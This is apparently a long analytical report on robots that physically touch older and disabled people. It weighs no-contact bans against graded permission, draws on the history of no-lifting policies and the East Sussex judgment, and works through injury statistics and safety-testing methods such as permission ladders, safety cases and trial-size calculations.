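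Staff generally find help with heavy work easier to accept than help with intimate care. Eggleston and colleagues cite a review in which nursing staff welcomed robots for indirect or physically demanding tasks but worried more about robots that bathe, feed or keep people company. They also cite a 2025 survey of family carers in Hungary, who most valued help with movement, daily tasks and emergency calls and were more hesitant about feeding and personal care. But among robots that work without a carer's help, feeding prototypes are much further along than lifting ones. The lifting aids already in Japanese homes only assist a carer. Eggleston and colleagues cite another review, which reports that feeding devices let patients eat more independently and reduced carers' hands-on work.

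*Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* reports interviews with nursing assistants in five facilities in Sichuan, China. They raised concerns about risks to residents and about who would be accountable. But most had no direct or sustained experience with care robots, so they were anticipating problems rather than reporting actual incidents.

Even in Japan, the newest care robots are not yet ready for ordinary wards. Giulia De Togni, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, writes in Asia Times (2026) that engineers in a Tokyo laboratory had tested a humanoid robot hundreds of times over several weeks on lifting a mannequin from a bed, with mixed results. In many of the tests she watched, staff had cleared the floor and adjusted the lighting, and some of the robots were partly or entirely under remote control. Some carers she met welcomed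 help with lifting, while others feared that care would become impersonal. She expects aids for lifting, mobility and routine monitoring to be the most widely accepted. Wright's experience with Hug suggests that carers can accept the idea of a lifting robot but still not want the actual machine.

### Accidents with ordinary care equipment

Japan also collects reports of accidents with care equipment, which show that even simple devices can be dangerous. The Techno-Aid Association, a foundation that collects the reports for the health ministry, received 456 reports of accidents and near misses between April 2023 and March 2025. Wheelchairs accounted for 160 of them. In a typical case, a person tries to stand up without putting the brake on and nearly falls backwards.

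Another 40 reports concerned alarms that warn staff when a resident wanders. In eight similar cases, the sensor missed a resident getting out of bed, and the resident nearly fell while trying to move alone. In six others, staff had forgotten to switch the alarm on. A device that never touches anyone can still contribute to an injury if carers rely on it and it doesn't work.

A second collection, the Techno-Aid Association's *厚生労働省、消費者庁、NITEが公開している介護機器に係る事故及びヒヤリハット情報*, includes more serious cases. It covers 75 accidents and near misses that government bodies published over the same two years. Electric scooters were involved in 22 of these, and 17 people died, mostly after driving off a road or being hit. One person died trapped between two parts of an electric bed's frame. Japan's health ministry also keeps a list of serious product accidents. Its first entry, from February 2021, is the death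 of a person in their eighties who fell from a stair lift.

These collections are useful for preventing accidents but not for working out how common they are. Care providers report voluntarily, and in July 2026 the association was still asking prefectures to encourage reporting. Of the 456 reports, 326 came in the first year and 130 in the second, a drop surely too large to be explained by safer care homes alone. The association also leaves out accidents caused by the product itself, except in some cases, such as when maintenance was poor or the cause is still under investigation. An injury caused by a known design fault in a robot would therefore normally be missing from its reports, though it could appear in the government's list of product accidents.

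Mitsubishi Research Institute (2021) asked Japanese facilities already using care robots about near misses with them, and turned the answers into a safety guide. According to the guide's introduction, there were still few cases to draw on.

### Accidents with humanoids

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers press reports of harm involving AI. Two of the 2025 events it lists involved humanoid robots made by Unitree.

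In the first, reported in December, a G1 was copying a man's movements during a test when it kicked him in the groin. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* describes him as an engineer and says he was in pain, and some press reports say he fell to his knees. One report attributes the kick to a delay between his movement and the robot's, while another says the robot misjudged the distance.

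If there was a delay, the accident is relevant to care, because an operator who washes someone through a remote-controlled robot also depends on it copying her movements almost immediately. If the person being washed turns their head and the robot's hand follows the operator half a second late, the hand could poke them in the eye instead of gently stroking their cheek.

In the second event, a larger H1 thrashed while hanging from a crane in a laboratory. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* says the crane collapsed and the robot narrowly missed technicians. Nobody was reported hurt. A bedridden person cannot step back as a technician can, which is a good reason to keep a powerful humanoid away from her bed until its maker can rule out such a failure.

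Neither robot was doing a care task, so a ban on washing people would not have prevented either accident. Following Unitree's advice to keep a safe distance would have prevented the kick.

The monitor also can't be used as a count of injuries. AI software summarises and classifies the reports, and its classifications are inconsistent. It labelled the H1's thrashing an "incident" although nobody was hurt. It gave most reports of the kick the same label, but classed one as only a "hazard" on the grounds that the article mentioned no injury. The monitor also relies on press reports, and the press is more likely to cover a humanoid filmed kicking a man in the groin than one that bruises a resident's wrist.

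### Why nobody can calculate an injury rate

An injury rate for humanoids cannot be calculated, because there is no count of injuries and no measure of exposure, such as hours of contact with people.

Sales are the closest thing to a measure of exposure to humanoid robots, and they are small. The International Federation of Robotics put 2025 sales of full-size humanoids at about 7,000. Its release, carried by LiveNews.co.nz, gives almost 34.2 million for consumer robots, nearly 5,000 times as many. The federation counts only sales reported by 238 suppliers and doesn't scale the figures up to the whole industry. Its humanoid figure also includes only robots taller than 140 cm, which leaves out the G1, the roughly 130 cm robot that kicked the engineer in the year's best-known injury.

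Sales figures also don't show how the robots are used. The federation says that most current uses are specialised and often need a human operator. A humanoid that spends a year moving boxes in a warehouse provides no evidence about whether robots can touch frail skin safely.

A rough calculation shows how little an absence of reports would prove. Suppose that one in a hundred of those 7,000 robots spent two hours a day in contact with frail people. That is a generous guess, given the makers' rules, and it comes to 70 × 2 × 365, or about 51,000 hours in a year. If injuries happen at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in H hours is:

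e^(−rH)

If nobody was injured in 51,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 51,000, or one injury every 17,000 hours. At that rate, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no injuries in that time. A care home with 50 residents who each need an hour of hands-on help a day provides about 18,000 hours of it a year, so that rate would mean about one injury a year in each such home.

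That assumes every injury is reported. If only one in ten were, the same clean record would be consistent with more than ten injuries a year in each home. Device makers must report injuries from powered exoskeletons, but no law or register requires owners to report a bruise from a household robot. A resident with dementia may also be unable to say where her bruise came from.

The true number of contact hours is probably far below 51,000, because the makers tell buyers to keep older and disabled people away from these humanoids. If buyers follow that advice, there will be hardly any reports of the robots injuring frail people, whether or not they are gentle enough to touch them.

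## Arguments for and against a blanket rule, and the precedent of no-lifting policies

Nobody can yet calculate how often a robot would hurt the people it touched, so makers and regulators have to choose a rule by argument and by looking at similar rules. In a close parallel from health care, many hospitals and councils have for decades told their staff not to lift people by hand, and there is evidence of how this affected the staff's backs and the people who needed lifting.

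### The case for a blanket rule

A blanket no-contact rule is easy to check. If a visiting daughter sees a robot's hand on her mother's arm, she knows the robot has broken the rule. Under graded permission, she would need to know whether this robot had passed its tests for washing forearms and whether her mother was one of the people it was allowed to wash.

Some nurses interviewed for *Perspectives on preventing musculoskeletal injuries in nurses* thought no-lifting policies were the best way to prevent injuries because they gave staff clear instructions. One expected that without such a policy, people would "do what they want to do", whatever their training.

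A ban also requires little judgment from the robot's AI model. A maker can enforce it with a sensor that stops the arm near a person, whereas a robot that may wash forearms but not faces has to tell them apart every time, on someone who is moving. The model could make mistakes, just as AutoRT's models still let some unsuitable tasks through despite the team's safety prompts.

A blanket ban on robots touching people matters most for those who can't object, such as a resident with advanced dementia who would rather wait for the nurse. It protects her even if nobody notices her distress.

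Commercial pressure is perhaps the best reason to allow no exceptions. *In the hands of machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) puts staffing at 75 to 80% of operating costs in Australia's high-care homes. A manager who may let a robot wash forearms while a carer watches will be tempted to send the carer elsewhere, then to let the robot wash the upper arm as well. Each step looks small and saves money for the people taking it. A rule against all contact is harder to weaken gradually.

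Detailed conditions also need someone to enforce them, and in private homes there may be nobody. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* (2025) summarises an engineering report which found that the United Kingdom has no clear framework for regulating care robots at home. The report is mainly about robots that talk and give reminders, and it recommends certification and a dedicated regulator rather than a ban. But until such a regulator exists, a blanket ban, though crude, may protect people better than detailed conditions because families can enforce it themselves.

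### Harm from help that never comes

The main weakness of a blanket rule is that it deals only with harm the robot does. Somebody writes an accident report if a robot drops a resident, but often nobody records that she lay in a wet bed for an hour because no carer was free. A company that forbids contact can therefore have a spotless safety record while the people around its robots go without help.

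The loss is also very uneven. Someone who needs only shopping and cleaning loses nothing under a no-contact rule, while someone who can't get to the toilet alone loses most of what a capable robot could do for her. Supporters of the rule can rightly reply that she is also the easiest person to injure, so great need alone doesn't justify contact. But a rule written for the frailest person may be far too strict for a 40-year-old with paralysed arms and healthy skin.

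Many disabled people object to such rules on principle. "Dignity of risk" is the idea that taking ordinary risks is part of a full life, and that protecting people from all of them harms them. Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, used the term in 1972. *Supporting me to stay safe and well guidance*, from Ireland's Health Service Executive, uses a similar term, "positive risk taking", and supports disabled people's right to decide for themselves.

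Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives similar advice in *Sensible risk assessment in care settings* (2024), though it doesn't use the phrase. It says that many care providers find it hard not to become risk-averse, partly because they fear the consequences if something goes wrong. In one example, a young person with learning disabilities wants to make tea but could be scalded by a full kettle. HSE suggests a dispenser that heats one cup at a time and a cup that is hard to spill. In another, a person with Down's syndrome wants to ride horses but may not fully grasp the danger. HSE suggests a suitable horse, protective clothing and close supervision.

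A similar approach to robots would let Henry Evans shave with one, as he has done, and focus on making the shaver and the arm safer. Forbidding him to do this would be odd when any other man his age can buy a razor. But dignity of risk is a weaker argument when someone else chooses. A son who wants a cheap robot to wash his mother isn't exercising her right to take risks. Unlike HSE's horse rider, who wants to ride, a resident with dementia may have expressed no wish about robots.

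### Objections to robot touch even when it is safe

Some critics would object even to a robot that could wash people without ever hurting them. Sparrow and Sparrow, a philosopher and an aged-care consultant, point out that many frail people have regular human contact only with the staff who lift, shower, dress and feed them, or who clean their rooms. They expect care homes to replace these staff with robots, whatever the designers intended. They also argue that older people experience control over their lives partly when another person takes their wishes seriously. A robot can't show them respect by carrying out their wishes.

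Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, argues that a future in which robots did all the caring would be a dystopia. He appeals to objective parts of welfare because looking at people's happiness alone would miss this. His argument is in some tension with the 2006 paper, which proposed asking older people themselves as a test of whether care robots are ethical. If residents tried a washing robot and liked it, the robot would pass that test, but the residents might still be living in the dystopia.

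The argument that robots will reduce human contact is serious, but it gives little support to a no-contact rule. Sparrow and Sparrow object to robots that clean, because a chat with the cleaner may be the best part of a lonely person's day. They accept robots that help staff lift and turn bedbound residents, as long as the home doesn't cut staff or hours. A no-contact rule allows the cleaning robots they oppose and can forbid the lifting aids they accept. A staffing rule, such as a minimum number of hours of human company for each resident, would address their worry better.

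*Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) raises a similar concern about meals. An automated spoon might be convenient, but it would remove an occasion for detailed and caring attention from another person. The paper cites a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago in which lonelier people were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. That link doesn't prove that loneliness causes the disease, because early Alzheimer's may also make people withdraw. Sharkey and Sharkey also fear that a machine used insensitively could make people feel like objects to be pushed and lifted.

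But Sharkey and Sharkey take the opposite danger just as seriously. They quote a woman who found her husband in hospital, almost in tears, after he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. The nurse told her, "Oh don't worry we would have changed the sheets". He was surrounded by people who could have helped him, and having to depend on when they were free humiliated him. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest that a robotic wheelchair he could summon himself might have spared him this, and that some people, given the choice, might prefer a robot for toileting or bathing. Much depends on who controls the robot, because the same machine could humiliate him if a hurried nurse used it to move him without asking.

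Optimists hope that homes can have both robots and human company. A People's Daily Online opinion piece from August 2026, *Les robots d'aide aux personnes âgées doivent considérer l'humain avant tout*, argues that the best care robots will take over the hardest tasks and give carers more time with people. Sparrow and Sparrow call such hopes naive. The Japanese subsidy lottery gives these hopes some support, though its effect on staff numbers shrank over time.

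### Comparing expected harms

Much of this disagreement is about what would happen if the robot weren't there. Let R be the expected harm each time a robot does the task, A the expected harm of the real alternative, and B the benefit that people lose if they can't use the robot. A ban is better when:

R > A + B

"Expected" harm means the chance of each injury multiplied by its severity. The same effect must not appear in both A and B, so the example below counts a missed meal only as a lost benefit, not as part of A.

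**Every number in this example is invented** to show how the comparison works. A bruise or scratch scores 1 point, as does missing a meal or not reaching the toilet in time. A broken bone, or choking that needs hospital treatment, scores 500. The totals are for 1,000 meals or 1,000 lifts.

Suppose a feeding robot scratches someone once in 100 meals and causes serious choking once in 25,000, for a score of 10 + 20 = 30. A carer causes fewer of both and scores 12. Suppose also that a lifting robot causes 50 bruises per 1,000 lifts and one broken bone per 2,000, for a score of 50 + 250 = 300. The scores for carers and hoists include injuries to staff.

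| Task | What would happen without the robot | R | A | B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | A carer feeds her | 30 | 12 | 10 | Ban |
| Feeding | Nobody comes | 30 | 0 | 1,000 | Allow |
| Lifting | Two carers lift her by hand | 300 | 120 | 50 | Ban |
| Lifting | Carers use a hoist | 300 | 40 | 50 | Ban |
| Lifting | Nobody comes, and she sometimes tries alone | 300 | 200 | 1,000 | Allow |

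*Invented scores per 1,000 meals or lifts. A hoist is no alternative for feeding, so that row doesn't exist.*

For a given task, the robot is equally dangerous in every row, but the better choice changes. With a carer at the table, banning the feeding robot is slightly better than allowing it. Allowing it would be better if the user valued eating without a carer at more than 18 points per 1,000 meals (about a fiftieth of a bruise per meal) instead of 10. Jonathan Ko might well value it that highly. A woman who looks forward to her carer's company would enter a negative number, and the ban would be much better for her.

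In practice, a person without a robot usually has a carer on most days and nobody on some. If a fraction p of meals would go without help, the harm from banning the feeding robot is 22 + 978p. This exceeds the robot's 30 when p is above about 0.8%, or roughly one meal in 120. For the lifting robot, with a hoist as the usual method, the harm from a ban is 90 + 1,110p, and the robot becomes the better choice only if nobody would come for more than about 19% of lifts. Small gaps in care can therefore justify using a robot for a low-risk task, but a lifting robot would need to be much safer unless the gaps were very large.

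Comparing the robot with no help at all can mislead, because being better than nothing is a low standard. At the invented rate, a resident whom the robot lifted eight times a day would break a bone about every eight months. A home that left her with nobody should probably buy a hoist and hire someone to use it. The comparison also creates a bad incentive, because a manager can make the same robot look like a good idea by cutting the night shift that used to lift residents with a hoist. Whoever makes the comparison should consider the care the home ought to provide as well as the care it provides now.

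Nobody yet knows the value of R. The feeding studies so far are too small to show whether it would be 30 or 300 for a real robot. Until tests narrow that range, a cautious person can reasonably choose the ban wherever a carer or hoist is available. The case for caution is weaker where the person would otherwise have nobody to help them, because harm is then nearly certain.

### What no-lifting policies did for staff

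In the United States in 2015, there were 18.7 sprains, strains and disc tears per 1,000 nursing assistants, compared with 7.2 per 1,000 construction workers, according to figures cited in *Do Technical Aids for Patient Handling Prevent Musculoskeletal Complaints in Health Care Workers?* (Hegewald, Berge and colleagues, 2018). Lifting and moving patients is a main cause. Under no-lifting policies, employers tell staff to stop doing this by hand and to use hoists, sliding sheets and other aids, sometimes with exceptions for emergencies.

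Injury claims usually fell where employers introduced no-lifting programmes. In Victoria, Australia, nurses' back injury claims fell by 24% and working days lost fell by 41% under a programme based on no-lifting principles, according to the state Department of Health's *Preventing back injuries in nursing*. A 2006 Washington State law required hospitals to buy lifting equipment and made $10 million in tax credits available to help them pay for it. *Back injury claims drop with no lift law* reports that claims for patient-handling back injuries that kept staff off work had fallen by about 32% by 2010.

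Controlled studies also suggest, though less firmly, that lifting equipment reduces injuries. Hegewald and colleagues found 11 such studies and could combine the results of four, in which injury claims were 22% lower with lifting equipment (95% confidence interval 10 to 32%). They rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low, because most studies were not randomised and many relied on claims, which miss injuries that staff don't report. An earlier review, *Interventions to prevent back pain and back injury in nurses*, found conflicting evidence on equipment and training.

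The improvements seen under no-lifting policies may not be due to the ban itself. Employers generally introduced equipment, training and new rules together, so it is hard to say what each contributed. The one randomised trial in the review, by Yassi and colleagues, compared hospital units with a "no strenuous lift" programme, units with a less strict "safe lifting" programme, and units that carried on as usual.

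| Group | Injury claims per 100,000 paid hours, before | One year after |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| Safe lifting | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| No strenuous lift | 9.3 | 6.1 |

Claims fell most in the group with the strictest rule, but that group started with the highest rate, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. Only the safe lifting group had significantly less low back pain in the weeks when the researchers asked. So a stricter rule didn't clearly protect staff better than a looser one with good equipment.

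In a study of home care nurses from the same review, the average number of lifts the nurses recorded fell from 35 to 21 after they received hoists, and the share with back pain over a year fell from 74% to 64%. The researchers suspected that relatives had begun using the hoists to do some of the lifting when no nurse was there. This may have been good for everyone, but it shows how a rule for one group can shift work to another. If robots may not lift or wash anyone, relatives will do much of that work, and their injuries are unlikely to appear in claims data.

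### People who waited, and people who fell

No-lifting policies harmed some disabled people. According to Community Care's *Lifting ban could end after high court ruling*, the Disability Rights Commission, then an official British body, believed that care workers who refused to lift people were infringing their human rights. Staff were following guidelines meant to protect hospital nurses from heavy patients, so disabled and older people could spend long periods stuck in the bath or on the toilet. Some also found the hoists painful.

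Hoists can be dangerous too. Lincolnshire County Council's *Reducing Hoist Accidents* describes an HSE analysis of 163 hoisting incidents. In 99 of them, the person fell from or out of the hoist. The biggest factor was a sling of the wrong size. The analysis covers only incidents that came to HSE's attention, so it can't be used to estimate how often hoists fail, but the incidents suggest that staff need training to use a hoist as much as they do to lift someone by hand.

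### The East Sussex judgment

The leading English case on these policies concerned two sisters, A and B, who were 26 and 22 and had profound physical and learning disabilities. They lived with their mother and stepfather, and needed someone to lift or move them out of bed or into the bath. Their parents wanted care staff to do some of this by hand, but East Sussex County Council wanted staff to use equipment. Munby (2003) gave the High Court's judgment in *A & Ors, R (on the application of) v East Sussex*.

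Community Care simplified the judgment when it reported that the judge had found the council wrong to impose a blanket ban (*Court rules council was wrong to impose total ban on manual lifting*, 2003). The council denied ever having a blanket ban, and in June 2002 it adopted a revised code that the Disability Rights Commission accepted as good practice. Munby held that the revised code was lawful. The parties still disputed how the council would apply it to the two sisters. An independent adviser hadn't finished her plans for each lift, so Munby set out the principles and left the council to complete the work.

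Munby did say that a policy forbidding all manual lifting was "most unlikely to be lawful". He said the same of a policy that allowed lifting only to save a life, or only when every other method was physically impossible. British safety law requires employers to avoid hazardous lifting "so far as is reasonably practicable" and to reduce the risk of any that remains. Munby read this as a duty to reduce risk, not eliminate it. Some lifting was unavoidable in caring for A and B.

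The sisters also had a human right to respect for their private life, which covers dignity and the chance to take part in the community, and in extreme cases the right not to suffer degrading treatment. Munby thought it likely to be unlawful for carers to leave them on the toilet for a long time, in bodily waste, or in a chair where they might develop pressure sores. It would probably also be unlawful to stop taking them swimming because the pool had no hoist.

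But he rejected the sisters' claim that, unless the risk to the carer was very high, carers should lift them by hand whenever hoisting distressed them. To illustrate the risk to staff, he described a nurse in an earlier case whose back injury from moving patients had left her incontinent, in constant pain and unable to have children. Neither side's rights automatically outweighed the other's, but he expected the balance to favour hoists for most routine daily lifts.

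Munby also doubted that human hands are always more dignified than machines. He accepted that people instinctively prefer human hands, but someone might prefer a relative's arms to a hoist and still prefer a hoist to a stranger's arms, or want to hoist herself out of the bath without even her husband's help. The same reasoning applies to robots, and it counts against the assumption that all disabled people find a machine's touch degrading.

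The case also shows how much work it takes to do without a simple rule. The family first went to court in February 2000, and three years later the adviser was still writing plans. Munby called the evidence "almost unmanageable". The adviser had to watch the sisters' routines and plan for ordinary days, power cuts and moments of panic. One day she saw B start to slide through the bottom of her sling on the way into the bath, and staff had to lift B in and out by hand. A maker with thousands of robots in people's homes couldn't do this for each owner, so someone local would have to.

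### Current guidance

British guidance now generally follows this approach. HSE's *Managing the risks of moving and handling* (2024) says that handling policies should not unreasonably restrict residents' rights to autonomy, privacy or dignity. Care providers should assess the whole home's needs and then each resident's, involving the resident or their family where possible. Each resident's care plan should record how much of their own weight they can support, whether they can cooperate, which sling they need and how many staff each transfer takes. NHS Employers states more bluntly that blanket policies "do not address the complex issues involved in moving people".

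None of this means a return to routine lifting by hand. HSE still wants employers to avoid hazardous handling where they reasonably can. It also notes that one person can operate a hoist but safe transfers often take two. A home with a hoist but only one carer on duty at 3 a.m. may therefore be unable to use it as an alternative to lifting by hand, and its paperwork would not show the problem.

### Where the analogy fails

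Councils' no-lifting policies protected nurses' spines, so Munby had to balance the interests of the nurse and the person being lifted, both of whom could be badly hurt. A no-contact rule for robots protects the person the robot would touch, and protects the robot's maker from being sued. If the person understands the risk and wants the help, the only safety at stake is her own, unless the robot could also injure a bystander. This makes a ban harder to justify for her than a no-lifting policy was. This argument doesn't apply to a resident who can't understand the choice, since she needs protection whether or not a nurse is also at risk.

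In other respects the comparison favours the makers. Human carers had been lifting people for centuries when employers told them to stop, so a no-lifting policy could take away help that disabled people already relied on, whereas a rule that keeps an unproven robot away from them removes nothing they have now. Munby also left difficult decisions to the carers' judgment, such as whether someone who couldn't speak was refusing a lift or only briefly upset, and called this the nature of the task. Nobody has shown that a robot can make that decision reliably. Munby also confined his principles to carers in disabled people's own homes, so they can't settle what a company may put in a robot's manual.

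The biggest difference between no-lifting policies and a blanket ban on robots touching people is that employers could forbid lifting by hand because they had hoists. The policies did most harm where hoists were missing, painful or too slow. A ban on robots that lift people would also leave the hoist available to anyone with enough staff to use it. But there is no established substitute for wiping someone clean after she has used the toilet. If a robot could do that safely and its maker still forbade it, she would have to wait for a carer.

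## How graded permission could be tested

Before a maker lets a robot clean someone who has used the toilet, it needs evidence from tasks in which a mistake does less harm. The ladder below shows one possible order for such tasks under graded permission. It combines hazards, measurements and trial results from research on care robots, but it is not an existing standard, and no regulator has adopted it.

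### A ladder of permissions

| Step | Main hazard | What to measure and limit | First users | Supervision at first | Evidence that opens the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No contact | Bumps and trips | Speed, and force in a collision | Anyone who agrees to have the robot around | Someone who can stop it | Months of chores, with every bump logged |
| 2. Handing over objects | Scalds; a fall while reaching | Temperature; the pull at which the robot lets go | People who sit steadily and can grip | Someone in the building | Thousands of handovers without a scald or fall |
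| 3. Light task contact on limbs | Torn skin; a trapped arm | Pressure, sideways drag, time on each patch of skin | People with sound skin and normal feeling who can say stop | A carer in the room | Skin checks the next day no worse than after a carer's wash |
| 4. Face and mouth | Eye injury; choking | Force and height of approach; size and timing of bites | People whom a clinician has judged able to swallow safely | Someone within reach who can treat choking | Months of full meals, with every cough logged |
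| 5. Partial support | A fall | Share of weight carried; reaction time to a slip | People who can stand with help and have passed a bone check | A trained carer within reach | Real and staged slips, all caught |
| 6. Full lifting | A drop; broken ribs | Pressure under the back and thighs; lowering speed | People well below the rated load who have passed a bone check | A trained carer with a hoist ready | No further step; removing the carer needs its own evidence |

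*An illustrative synthesis, not a published standard.*

The third column has no numbers because nobody has measured how much drag or steady pressure frail skin can bear. A maker would therefore have to start well below the forces that carers use.

The steps are ordered by how badly a mistake could hurt someone. Feeding comes after washing because a fork can blind someone, even though feeding robots are closer to everyday use. An arm built only for feeding shouldn't have to wash forearms first, so its maker could apply directly for step 4. The lower steps matter more for a general-purpose robot because it uses the same hands and the same learned model for every task, so if it often spills tea when handing it over, it shouldn't be allowed to feed anyone.

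Each permission would apply to one robot model, one task and one person. A woman with a weak left arm might let the robot wash that arm, while her neighbour, who has lost feeling in his feet through diabetes, might only let it hand him things. At each step, a maker should change either the task or the supervision, but not both. If the robot starts washing upper arms in the same week that the carer starts leaving the room, and someone is bruised, the maker won't know which change caused it.

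Cleaning someone after she uses the toilet doesn't fall clearly under one step. The contact is light, but the skin is often fragile and she may need support while she leans or turns. A maker would need the permissions for limbs and for partial support, and then separate tests for this task.

### From simulation to the home

Surgeons have a similar problem with new devices, because the result depends on the operator as well as the device, and both change during testing. In 2009, surgeons and researchers published the IDEAL framework, which has five stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. A team tries a procedure on a few patients, refines it on a somewhat larger group, and then has more surgeons use it until they agree on the technique. A randomised trial comes next, because an earlier trial would test a procedure the team was still changing. Researchers then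 use registries to look for rare or late harm. A version for devices adds a stage before the first patient.

For a care robot, that early stage would begin with simulation, which is cheap and hurts nobody. The simulated bodies need to vary as much as real residents do. Miller and colleagues trained a lifting program that could handle people 115 to 180 cm tall and weighing 11 to 33 kg, but the heaviest weighed about as much as a ten-year-old. When a simulated patient slips, the program usually starts again with her back in bed. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, points out that resetting a simulated episode doesn't demonstrate physical recovery. A useful test would continue after the slip and check whether the robot can get her down safely.

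The next stage of testing uses instrumented dummies. The technical report ISO/TR 23482-1 (2020) describes methods for testing personal care robots, including tests of stability and of safety-related controls. Makers choose the tests and settings based on their own risk assessments. For care, the tester should also cause faults on purpose, by covering a camera, wetting the floor, cutting the power or jerking the dummy's arm. The dummy needs skin that can tear so that the tester can detect one of the most likely injuries.

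Healthy volunteers can report discomfort, which a dummy can't. They can also let an arm go limp or pull away without warning. But a 25-year-old who pretends to be frail still has strong bones and quick reflexes, so a good result justifies only a supervised trial with the people who would use the robot.

The first users should understand the robot and be able to stop it. Researchers should compare the robot with what the person would otherwise have, such as a carer or a hoist, and record whether she ends up clean, dressed and unhurt. Bruises can take a day to appear, so somebody should check her skin the next morning. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026), a review of robots that run on large AI models, calls for comparisons registered in advance and longer trials in real settings. Much of its advice is about conversation but applies at least as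 strongly to touch.

Monitored home use comes last and corresponds to IDEAL's long-term study. The robot should log every force above its normal range, every emergency stop and every refusal, and people outside the company should be able to read the log. An automatic log wouldn't depend on busy staff filling in a form, as Japan's voluntary accident reports do, but it would still miss harm that the robot can't sense.

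### A safety case for dressing

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For a dressing robot, the main claim might be that it can pull a cardigan sleeve onto Mrs Jones's left arm while she sits in her bedroom chair, without seriously injuring her. Supporting claims would cover the grip, the force on her arm, her ability to stop the robot, and what happens if the cloth catches. An assessor can challenge each claim separately, which is harder with a single score for the whole robot.

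The University of York in England has done much of the work on safety cases for autonomous machines. Its Assuring Autonomy programme published guidance that, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*, was the first to define a detailed process for building a safety case. The programme also funded research on how a robot that helps people dress should respond to a critical event safely and in keeping with social and ethical norms.

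The University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare* describes a related project on CHIRON, a prototype robot that hangs from the ceiling and supports frail older people. The team ran workshops with care providers in hospitals and residential homes, then used the results to write safety requirements for tasks such as helping someone stand. Consulting care providers first is sensible because engineers who start from the machine may never think of situations such as a resident standing up while holding her handbag.

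Hazards are harder to list in care than in a factory. Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues argue in *Safety assessment review of a dressing assistance robot* that established methods of hazard analysis cannot easily cover continuous physical contact with people in good time and at reasonable cost. An arm in a sleeve can be stiff, wet, ticklish or moving, which gives an analyst more conditions to consider than a machine guard that is either open or shut.

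The most detailed attempt for dressing comes from the University of Manchester. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) starts from 146 requirements that earlier researchers had derived from hazards in robot dressing. Over ten weeks, the team rewrote these as 117 distinct rules in a structured language that software can analyse. One rule makes the robot stop at once if it loses track of the user. If the garment won't move, another rule makes the robot pause, tell the user and ask what to do.

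The rewriting exposed how vague the original requirements were. The team had to decide that "timely" meant within 30 seconds in one case, and that detecting collisions with "high accuracy" meant a probability of at least 0.9. It based such figures on an expert's experience of laboratory dressing experiments. Under the second rule, the robot could miss one potential collision in ten, which would be acceptable only if something else, such as a limit on motor force, made the missed ones harmless. Writing the rules also doesn't show that any robot obeys them. A related project, *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), monitors the task while the robot is dressing someone and adjusts the robot's behaviour.

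### How many clean lifts are enough?

Rachman and colleagues caution against trusting impressive success rates, because a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of these would be harmless, so a trial of lifting should count serious injuries directly, although this will be difficult because they will probably be rare.

Suppose each lift has the same small chance p of causing a serious injury, and the lifts are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no injuries in n lifts is:

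(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the result is:

p ≈ 3/n

To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, a maker therefore needs about 300,000 lifts without a serious injury. If one such injury happens, the maker needs about 474,000 lifts in total.

A robot that did 40 lifts a day, the average for a Japanese care worker, would need more than 20 years to reach 300,000 lifts. A hundred robots could do it in 75 days. But if the true rate of serious injury were one in 10,000 lifts, the robots would seriously injure about 30 people before the trial finished. The trial therefore needs a rule for stopping early. If it stopped at the first serious injury, it would end after about 10,000 lifts on average at that rate.

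One injury in 100,000 lifts is also less strict than it sounds. If the robot lifted a resident eight times a day, or 2,920 times a year, the resident would have about a 3% annual chance of serious injury. A home with 50 such residents could expect three injuries every two years. Nobody has counted hoist injuries well enough to show whether that would be better or worse than current care.

A trial needs many different people as well as many lifts, because the 3/n rule assumes that the lifts are independent. A company could reach 300,000 lifts by lifting the same 30 residents 10,000 times each, but it would learn little about the risk to the next resident, who might have a brittle spine. If the robot hurt none of the 30, it could still be dangerous for about one resident in ten, by the same rule applied to people instead of lifts.

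### Reducing the number of trials

A second, independent safeguard can reduce the burden enormously. Suppose the robot can drop someone only if its grip slips and a separate catching strap also fails. If it makes 900 lifts without a slip, the upper bound on slipping is 3/900. If the strap then catches a dummy in each of 1,000 staged slips, the upper bound on its failure is 3/1,000. The chance of both is at most:

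3/900 × 3/1,000 = 1/100,000

This takes 1,900 trials instead of 300,000, but the combined figure has a confidence of about 90% rather than 95%. The method also fails if one cause can defeat both safeguards. For example, a power cut might loosen the grip and disable the strap's motor at once. The strap also does not prevent injuries that happen without a drop.

An independent force limit is easier to test. A clutch or a simple separate controller can cap the motors' force, whatever movement the learned model outputs. On a test bench, a machine that tested the limit every five seconds could do so 300,000 times in less than three weeks. But a force limit can't stop a robot from gently letting go of someone.

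Near misses are useful to count because they are more common than injuries. If the grip slips once in 100 lifts and an improvement cuts this to once in 1,000, a few thousand lifts will show the difference. The comparison is useful only if slips and injuries have the same causes. A robot that squeezes harder will slip less and may break more ribs, so the maker has to track both slips and injuries.

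Narrowing the task also reduces what a maker has to test. Washing one person's forearm in one chair involves far fewer situations than washing anybody anywhere, but the resulting evidence covers only that forearm and that chair.

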